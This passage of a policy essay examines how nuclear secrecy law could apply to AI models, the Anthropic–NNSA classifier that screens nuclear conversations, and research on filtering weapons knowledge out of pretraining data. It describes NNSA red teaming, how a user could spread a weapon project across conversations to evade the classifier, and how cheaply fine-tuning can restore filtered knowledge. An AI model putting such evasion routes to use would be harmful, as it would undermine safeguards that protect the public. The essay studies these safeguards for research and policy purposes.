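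The consequences for a closed model would also be severe. If its weights were Restricted Data, the engineers who trained it would need security clearances to keep working with them lawfully. Zhang and Henderson avoid this result by relying on the developer's filters, but they also describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous". If users can get around the filters, open and closed models differ only in degree.

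In practice, the operator of a closed model can block an answer, correct the filter and cut off a user, and a court could order it to do so. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an injunction would be useful only before publication, when the government would have the least evidence of harm and the constitutional objection would be strongest.

### The First Amendment

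The objections that lawyers raised to Part 26 in 1967 apply to AI developers too, and no court has settled them. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee in 1980 that a statute could not make public information secret again, and he supported an exception for information that is already widely known.

Whether model weights count as speech is also an open question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a weights file the way programmers read source code. Its publisher could argue that other researchers study and modify it, while the government could answer that most people just run it, like a machine. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but a court would have to decide whose speech they are. Users might also claim a right to receive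 those answers.

The developer's best argument may be lack of fair notice. Warren rejected this argument from the *Progressive*, but the magazine had a finished article that officials could mark up, whereas a model can produce an unlimited number of answers. The guides that would show which answers are secret are often secret themselves, and a developer could hardly design a reliable filter without them. The House committee criticized a similar practice in cryptography, paraphrasing the National Security Agency's message to authors as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

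A developer could still lose, because judges are likely to be cautious about a working weapon design no matter what produced it. But the government would have a stronger case against a company that knowingly released specific instructions than against one whose model might be able to assemble such instructions.

### State laws

The Act could also override state laws on AI. Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, and sometimes when Congress has taken over a whole subject (field pre-emption). In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act might have pre-empted part of the bill, because the Act already regulates nuclear information and has no "savings clause" preserving the states' powers.

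Their argument is plausible for a state law that decides which nuclear facts a model may reveal, but much weaker for a law about the harm a model causes or the tests a developer must run. The Act's section on cooperation with the states preserves their authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law. The Act does not cover chemical and biological risks, which SB 1047 also addressed.

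Congress has considered far broader pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state regulation of AI in a budget bill, but the final version omitted it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes a second attempt that November, through the annual defense bill. Neither proposal depended on the Atomic Energy Act, and a broad enough moratorium would have made the narrower question about nuclear information much less important.

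### What the government has done so far

Zhang and Henderson ask the government to set thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and to tell developers how to test for them. They note that a few large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones need a clear procedure. No official guidance, bill or lawsuit applying the Restricted Data provisions to AI models seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but emphasizes that Congress must give an agency the authority to do so.

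Officials have used other means to restrain AI companies. In 2026, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, since the government had no specific authority to block a model's release. The government also imposed an export ban on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The security expert Alex Stamos criticized the ban in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. The discussion concerned whether users could get working code for computer attacks, which the Atomic Energy Act does not cover.

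Informal pressure also has a long history in nuclear secrecy. At House hearings in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the threat of using the Act was a more important weapon than the Act itself, and the lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". The centrifuge companies, KMS and the owners of the laser process all cooperated without a court order, but they could keep their methods secret and still hope to sell fuel or energy. An AI company sells answers, and a developer that publishes weights gives away the whole model, so either might have more reason to resist.

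## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has worked with the government on nuclear risks since 2024 without a court order. Its partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones. The classifier works somewhat like a reviewer with a classification guide, but it screens what people ask a chatbot instead of government documents.

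### What neither side could show the other

A developer can't easily build a filter for secrets it is not allowed to see. The NNSA knows which details matter, but it could not simply hand over its guides, since a guide can itself be secret. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the agency could not read real conversations and mark the dangerous ones. Anthropic describes this information gap, rather than any technical problem, as the hardest part of the project.

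The NNSA started by "red teaming" Anthropic's models, or trying to get dangerous answers out of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, its staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model before. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release, and in October President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

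After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that let Anthropic's staff read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, which are invented messages, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier.
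4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle.

In the example of the plant that paints bombs gray, one indicator might be a user trying to work out how many bombs the plant paints in a month. Anthropic's staff could recognize this without knowing the number. They would still learn from the indicator that the number is sensitive, so the NNSA had to choose carefully what to include.

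This choice also limits the test. Anthropic could not write prompts about any subject too secret to put on the list, so the classifier's score does not show how it would handle such prompts. The NNSA could test those subjects itself in a classified setting, but it could hardly publish the result.

### The test results

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and did not flag any benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first misreported the 5.2% as the share of benign conversations labeled harmful, and later corrected it.

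Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of benign prompts, but the error rates imply that about 80 of the 300 prompts were benign. Every error was a missed concerning prompt. These errors made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning.

Eighty benign conversations are too few to measure a low false-positive rate precisely. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. By a similar calculation, the true detection rate probably lies between 91% and 97%.

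Even these ranges hold only if the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations and Anthropic had not already adjusted the classifier to suit them. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic does not say whether it kept a set of unused prompts for the final measurement. If it did not, the results are probably better than the classifier would achieve on new prompts.

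### When almost every flag is false

Even a small false-positive rate matters because very few chatbot users want to build a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 concerning ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be false, even though it would label about 99% of all conversations correctly.

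The table uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test and the 3.7% upper limit calculated above. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Concerning conversations | Benign ones wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
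| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,480 | 9,900 | 51% |

The first two rows are probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and the classifier should almost never flag those. The last row might describe a classifier that sees only conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic calls such conversations rare but gives no figure. To show that the false-positive rate was as low as 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts without a false positive.

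Another Anthropic monitoring system gives an idea of how such a classifier works in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a program that monitors employees' use of Claude for coding to detect harmful actions by the model. In one test it caught 91% of synthetic examples, close to the nuclear classifier's score. In real use it raises about 10,000 flags a week. Other programs remove common false alarms and summarize the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The company had found no action that would contribute significantly to the dangers it was looking for.

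### After deployment

Anthropic first put the nuclear classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. It soon flagged harmless conversations, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier mistook some discussions of this news for attempts at misuse. A later step called hierarchical summarization, in which a program reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these discussions as being about current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data.

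News of this kind makes the base-rate problem worse. It prompts many more innocent conversations about nuclear weapons but probably doesn't make many more people want to build one, so a larger share of the classifier's flags will be false.

Context can also make harmless-looking conversations more worrying. Someone could spread a weapon project over many conversations, each too harmless on its own to flag, much as a writer can compile a secret from public sources. As Anthropic describes it, the summarization step would not catch this because it reviews only conversations the classifier has already flagged.

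In real use, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own red teamers sent Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that it was running. This is useful evidence that it worked outside the original test, though a careful spy would presumably send less obvious prompts.

The harm a false flag does depends on how the company responds to it. An engineering student may never notice a flag that only leads to further review, but can't finish the coursework if the flag blocks the answer. In June 2026, Anthropic chose a response between these two for the new classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry among other subjects. A flagged request in the Claude apps goes to an older model, and the user learns which model handled it. The company accepted less precise classifiers so that it could release Fable sooner.

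Telling a user that the classifier flagged their conversation reveals which nuclear subject is sensitive, which is what the Energy Department's "no comment" policy was meant to avoid. Silent monitoring reveals less, but it leaves the user with an answer that may be dangerous.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she considers the whole effort a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any and the classifier is pointless.

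Anthropic published its reasons before she made this criticism, and they start from a different premise. The company argues that the physics behind reactors also applies to weapons, and that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, a model could be dangerous because of what it can do with ordinary physics, even without access to secret documents.

Khlaaf's argument works well for secrets that consist of human decisions, such as how many bombs a plant painted last month, because Claude can't derive them from physics. It works less well for facts of nature and techniques. The Livermore physicists designed their bomb from open sources, and a model that became as good at physics as they were might do the same.

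It is also hard to be sure that Claude's training data contains no secrets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company's web crawler does not enter password-protected pages. But a crawler could collect secrets that were leaked onto the open web.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons at or near the level of a specialist, mainly in a few areas. They also found that it made arithmetic errors and had difficulty going beyond published approaches. A model can evidently help someone who wants a weapon by selecting and organizing public knowledge, even when it discovers little itself. It is uncertain whether this is also true of nuclear weapons, because the NNSA's findings are secret.

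That secrecy makes the charge of theater hard to answer. The NNSA helped build safeguards after a year of testing, which suggests that its staff saw some risk, at least from future models. But outsiders cannot check whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer, or repeat the classifier test without the indicators and prompts. Khlaaf made a similar complaint about Anthropic's computer-security claims. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that the company gave no false-positive rates and made it harder for experts to validate what it said. Anthropic did give a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, though it was based on only about 80 benign prompts.

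The classifier might be useful even if Khlaaf is right about the model. A person who repeatedly asks for help with a nuclear weapon may be worth investigating whether or not Claude can provide it. In that case, the classifier is mainly a way of finding suspicious people, and its false positives affect users' privacy as well as their convenience.

### Adoption and testing in 2026

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum now has a program on nuclear and radiological threats. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the program as developing a shared understanding of the dangers, tests and safeguards. The program will release material only after expert review, because publications might reveal dangerous information or draw attention to it. No other developer seems to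 have announced that it uses the classifier, although one could be using it without saying so.

Anthropic has given nuclear weapons a lower priority. In May 2025, its safety policy's thresholds for stronger protection covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, its weapon thresholds have mentioned only chemical and biological weapons, including in the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The February 2026 *Risk Report* also has two categories for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the report covers only the threats it considers most important.

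Anthropic's reports on individual models have a similar emphasis. The Opus 4.6 system card, also from February, has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about twelve pages on biological risks. In June, the summary of weapon risks for Claude Mythos 5 covered chemical and biological weapons, and none of the new classifiers was for nuclear subjects.

These priorities are reasonable if fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, since a chatbot cannot supply any. Anthropic may still be running the nuclear classifier, because the June list covers only additions to the company's standard safeguards, and its usage policy deals with risks outside the thresholds. But the public can now learn much more about how Anthropic tests for biological weapons than about how anyone tests for nuclear ones.

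The NNSA partnership ran into political trouble in the same month as the rewrite. On February 27, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.

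The order did not require Anthropic to remove the classifier, which runs on the company's own traffic. But NNSA staff can't test Claude without using the model, and Anthropic had released several models since August 2025. Indicators from tests on older models may not cover what newer ones can do. The White House later took the lead in improving relations with the company, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an account of a further dispute that June. Neither the Energy Department nor Anthropic seems to have announced the review's outcome for nuclear testing.

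In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it did not release the document. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, has a key role in the program. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies are taking part. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers nuclear weapons or gives the NNSA any part in the testing.

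## Removing weapons knowledge from AI training data

The nuclear classifier screens what people ask Claude once the model has been trained. A data filter removes chosen text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. Filtering matters most for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Researchers have tested filters on chemical, biological and medical text, but nobody seems to have published results for nuclear knowledge.

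### How a data filter works

Building and testing a filter takes four steps:

1. People, or another AI model, label example texts as harmful or harmless.
2. The developer trains a classifier on the examples. It gives any new text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how harmful it looks.
3. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every text that scores above it.
4. The developer trains one model on the remaining text and another on unfiltered text, then compares them.

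In the example of the plant that paints bombs gray, suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to an order that states how many bombs to paint, 0.6 to an article on painting metal casings, and 0.1 to a guide to painting a house. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the order, while a threshold of 0.5 also removes the article. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text, so whoever sets it must weigh risk against benefit, as officials do when they write a classification guide.

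### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They lacked labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model produced harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. A version of the model that does not refuse requests produced harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

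The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for dangerous names to a large language model with written rules. They compared most of them by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches with the share of flagged text that is harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data. They instead scanned all of it with a much smaller model trained on labeled examples, which scored 0.94.

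Chen and colleagues also tried adding Sonnet as a second step. This made the filter useless, and the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had scored well. In the end they used the small classifier alone.

At the selected threshold, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25%. Filtering therefore cut the model's lead over guessing from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, a relative reduction of 33%. Each accuracy figure could be off by 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could be from about 25% to 41%. The filtered model showed no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics varied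 between thresholds.

The model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology survived the filter, which is encouraging because an overly aggressive filter would damage that first. But even the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of the dangerous subjects. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models score between about 65% and 86% on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Anthropic's experiment shows that a filter can reduce a small amount of dangerous knowledge, but not how much it would lower the score of a model that would otherwise get 80%.

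WMDP covers biology, chemistry and computer security but not nuclear weapons, so neither the synthetic harmful documents nor the final test included nuclear questions. The classifier also screened for nuclear material and may have removed some, but the experiment could not detect any effect on the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

### Deep Ignorance

A larger test, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, covers only biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tried to keep them from learning about subjects related to biological weapons.

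The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document for keywords that a language model collected from about 24,000 biology papers. About 92% of documents pass this check and go into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. Because the keyword check clears most documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

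The main results come mostly from the first stage, the keyword check. For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword check caught, about 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in only one version, for the specially selected text at the end of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence for a broad and rather crude filter.

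They also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, well above the scores of Anthropic's models. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second test, in which they could not compare the possible answers with one another. Filtering did not reduce their abilities outside biology.

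The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. They withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the dangerous subjects, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

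Filtering did not stop a model from using text that someone supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked many of these answers, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for the right passage may not need the model. This is true if the passage states the answer plainly, but less so if the user needs help understanding it.

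### The cost of putting knowledge back

Training a model on 300 million tokens costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 if suitable text were already available. Maiwald and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, but restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost about $80.

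Finding text that would teach a model the filtered knowledge may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP and its associated datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. For nuclear weapons, the best such text is classified. Anyone who had it would already have the information the filter was meant to hide, though a model might still help explain it. But unlike fissile material, a collection of suitable text is easy to copy once it exists.

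Resistance to fine-tuning also depends on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training text. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, its largest filtered model, with a billion weights, predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This test differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model can probably learn how medical papers are written long before it learns the facts in them. Still, the figure of 300 million tokens from *Deep Ignorance* should not be taken as typical of filters.

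Glarou and Jaggi got better results by using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 steps of ordinary training. Catching up then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. A nuclear version would require the developer to keep the dangerous documents and train on them.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

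In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from training documents and kept the rest. An article about growing vegetables in water might lose only a few words about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability.

The researchers tested two methods of token-level filtering. In the first, the model can read the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model does not see them either. Both methods keep much of the useful text that would be lost by deleting a whole document because of one sentence. For the same loss of medical ability, token-level filtering preserved more knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers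 wanted to keep, than document-level filtering did.

With the second method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

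Labeling individual tokens is harder than labeling documents. One study labeled tokens with a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognizable topics, then used those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. The classifier disagreed with the tool's labels on about 11% of tokens. Adding random labeling errors quickly made filtering less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing a token partly made up for a poor classifier, but also removed more harmless text.

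A model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. After refusal training, token-filtered models, which had medical tokens hidden during their original training, refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. But the token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and refuse the other.

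### Marking instead of deleting

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep dangerous text in the training data but mark it, a method they call Token Inoculation. They put a special token before each hazardous sentence in biology papers and trained existing models further on the result. They then trained the models to answer dangerous questions when the token was present and refuse when it was absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the token in normal use, so the public should get refusals.

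In Lee and colleagues' main model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its average on a selection of MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained only to refuse scored even lower on the biology questions, at 1.9%, but its MMLU average dropped to 47.9% because it also refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 questions on ordinary virology, compared with 33 for the model trained with marked text. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse more selectively if it has learned the material it is meant to withhold.

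For multiple-choice questions, marking about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers gave the best balance. Marking 25% left more dangerous knowledge accessible, while marking 86% damaged ordinary virology. The program scores sentences by comparing their wording with two lists of keywords, which is a rough way to decide which ones to mark. In one example that Lee and colleagues print, it marked a sentence about how the immune system controls a common virus but not the sentences around it.

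Marking is unsuitable for published weights because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the weights could try to extract it. In the tests, typing the special token into a question did not work and slightly increased refusals. Marking is like keeping a secret report in a locked archive, where authorized readers can use it but it can also be stolen, while filtering is more like never writing the report.

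### Detail or subject

The Energy Department's rules presume that general descriptions of nuclear processes are open and that the details of critical steps are secret. Most of the successful filters removed a whole subject, such as medicine, or every document with certain biology words, regardless of how detailed the material was. Anthropic's filter came closest to selecting material by its detail, and its effect was modest.

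The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also suggests that filtering limits harmful abilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviors. Neighboring subjects also overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The stronger of its two filters also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, because articles on those subjects were likely to contain biology.

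WMDP is a compromise between restricting specific details and restricting whole subjects. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into general science, which a model should keep, a middle level close to dangerous work, and directly dangerous instructions. The test covers only the middle level, which resembles the "buffer area" that reviewers argued about in 1946. Li and colleagues hope that removing this level will also remove the most dangerous knowledge, and there is some evidence that it does. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after training to remove the knowledge. But that training also removed knowledge of introductory virology.

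A buffer around nuclear weapon design would probably include much of reactor physics, which engineers, students and regulators need. A nuclear filter should therefore judge text by how detailed it is, but the experiments do not show that such a filter would make a model much safer. Some developers have not begun to filter by type of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and mentions detection of individual harms only as future work.

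### Passages or documents

The results give much clearer support for marking individual passages. Token-level filtering worked better than document-level filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiments and, by a smaller margin, in Glarou and Jaggi's. Short passages can teach a model more than their length suggests. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

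Portion marking appealed to officials mainly because it would save work for later reviewers, but its benefit to an AI developer is that the model can keep learning from the rest of a page that contains weapons information.

But secrecy makes this rule hard to apply to nuclear text, because only people with clearances know which passages to label as sensitive. Under the Energy Department's "no comment" policy, officials avoid confirming which public statements are secret, so the government could hardly give Anthropic a set of public texts with every secret passage marked. The NNSA could give developers less specific signs of danger, as it did for the nuclear classifier, but this would make the filter less precise. It could also run a filter on its own computers, though the developer would then have to give the government its training data.

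### Scattered clues

A filter that checks each passage separately cannot recognize a secret that can be pieced together from harmless ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether models can work out facts that their training data never state. In one experiment, a model trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris. In others, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could describe the rule connecting them. The models did this without seeing the clues together in a question or writing out any reasoning.

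Later results are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to tell which one had produced a piece of text, though not for every kind of behavior. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such ability. These facts are much simpler than a weapon design, and the clues were added in a short period of extra training, not mixed in with billions of other documents. But the models are old by current standards, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

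Models can also combine clues in the text they are given. *WildTrace* (2026) measures how well they connect evidence spread through a long document. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 75 out of 100, and the leading models' scores declined only gradually as documents got longer. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests whether an observer can infer a company's private information from an AI research assistant's web searches, even if no single search reveals it.

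None of these experiments involves weapons, but together they show that a model can still learn a fact when every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data. The Livermore physicists showed that a reader who is good enough at physics can also calculate what is missing.

A government reviewer cannot know what else a reader has seen, but a developer has the entire pretraining data and could in principle search it for revealing combinations of texts. In practice there are too many combinations to check, so it makes more sense to test the trained model for the knowledge the filter was supposed to remove, then trace which texts contributed to it. Chen et al. and Rathi and Radford both suggest choosing which texts to filter by measuring their influence on a model's dangerous abilities. People with security clearances would have to run the test for nuclear design knowledge.

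### What is already public

Before classifying a fact, officials consider whether it is already widely known. A developer who applied this test strictly to training data would filter almost nothing, since most pretraining text comes from public sources. Developers remove public text for a different reason. An assistant trained on it could explain it to millions of people who would otherwise have to find, select and understand the material themselves.

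The rule is still useful for deciding which text to remove. A detail in three obscure reports is easier to remove, and harder for a user to find, than a fact in every encyclopedia. To remove the encyclopedia fact, a filter would have to catch nearly all of the thousands of documents that contain it, and a user could look it up anyway. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of the documents. A nuclear filter should concentrate on rare technical detail and leave in well-known facts, including the "fact that" statements that officials have declassified.

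The removed text also needs protection, because the documents removed by a good nuclear filter would be a compilation of the most useful public writing on weapon design. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their biology filter had removed.

### Four texts

The table shows the likely result when a developer applies three kinds of filter to four texts: a textbook chapter on reactor physics, a history of the Manhattan Project, a news report on the *Progressive* case, and a public paper in which a reviewer with a clearance has marked one section as design detail.

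| Text | Keyword filter | Document classifier | Passage classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-physics chapter | Removes it | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
| History of the Manhattan Project | Removes it | Uncertain | Keeps nearly all of it |
| News report on the 1979 case | Removes it | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
| Paper with marked design detail | Removes it | Removes it | Removes the marked section |

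The keyword filter treats all four alike because they share a vocabulary. The filter would make the model safer but leave it with little information about nuclear power or Cold War history.

The chapter should stay in the training data because it explains a general mechanism and is in any university library. It still contributes to the compilation problem, since reactor physics includes some of what a model would need to reason about weapons.

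A history of nuclear weapons is the best argument for judging passages rather than whole documents. It may have 400 pages about people and politics and one paragraph that reveals too much about weapon design. A document classifier has to keep or remove the whole book, and its decision may depend on how much that paragraph raises the average score.

The news report contains no design information, but it uses alarming words and mentions a hydrogen bomb article, so a classifier might wrongly flag it as dangerous. Anthropic's nuclear classifier did this with news from the Middle East. Most of what a filter removes will probably be harmless, as was most of what that classifier flagged. But losing one news report does much less damage than refusing a student's question, because other reports cover the same events.

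The marked paper looks easiest because a reviewer has already done the difficult part, which is identifying the section. Without the mark, the developer might not notice that it was different from the rest. Token Inoculation would keep the section and teach the model to use it only after a special token. That would be a bad choice if the section is Restricted Data, because it would mean deliberately training a model on information the developer may have no right to possess. Deleting the section is safer, though quotations from it may survive in other documents.

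### Filters as tools for censors

A program that removes weapon designs from training data can just as easily remove information about a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who improve such methods are also improving tools for censorship. They consider filtering pretraining data the hardest method for a censor to use, because it requires training a model from scratch, but also the one with the deepest effect. A model trained without the information cannot repeat it unless someone supplies it later.

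Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where, according to press reports they cite, AI companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of keywords that conflict with official values. The Communist Party's newspaper has developed a collection of approved text for training. Censorship can also affect models whose developers did not intend it. They also cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because censors had already screened so much of the text available in it.

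Ball and Hackemann do not want research on safeguards to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They propose that developers disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests for suppressed information. They also want competition among models, so that users have alternatives. These remedies would do little where the government is the censor and controls which models people may use. They also consider the reply that the danger is exaggerated, since a government can already ban foreign models and courts in democracies can protect free speech.

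Filtering is harder to notice than that reply implies. Users can see that a banned model is missing, and a refusal shows them that a subject is off limits, but a filtered model may just give a poor answer. A developer could at least show users where the gaps are by training the model to refuse questions on filtered subjects, which Rathi and Radford showed is possible.

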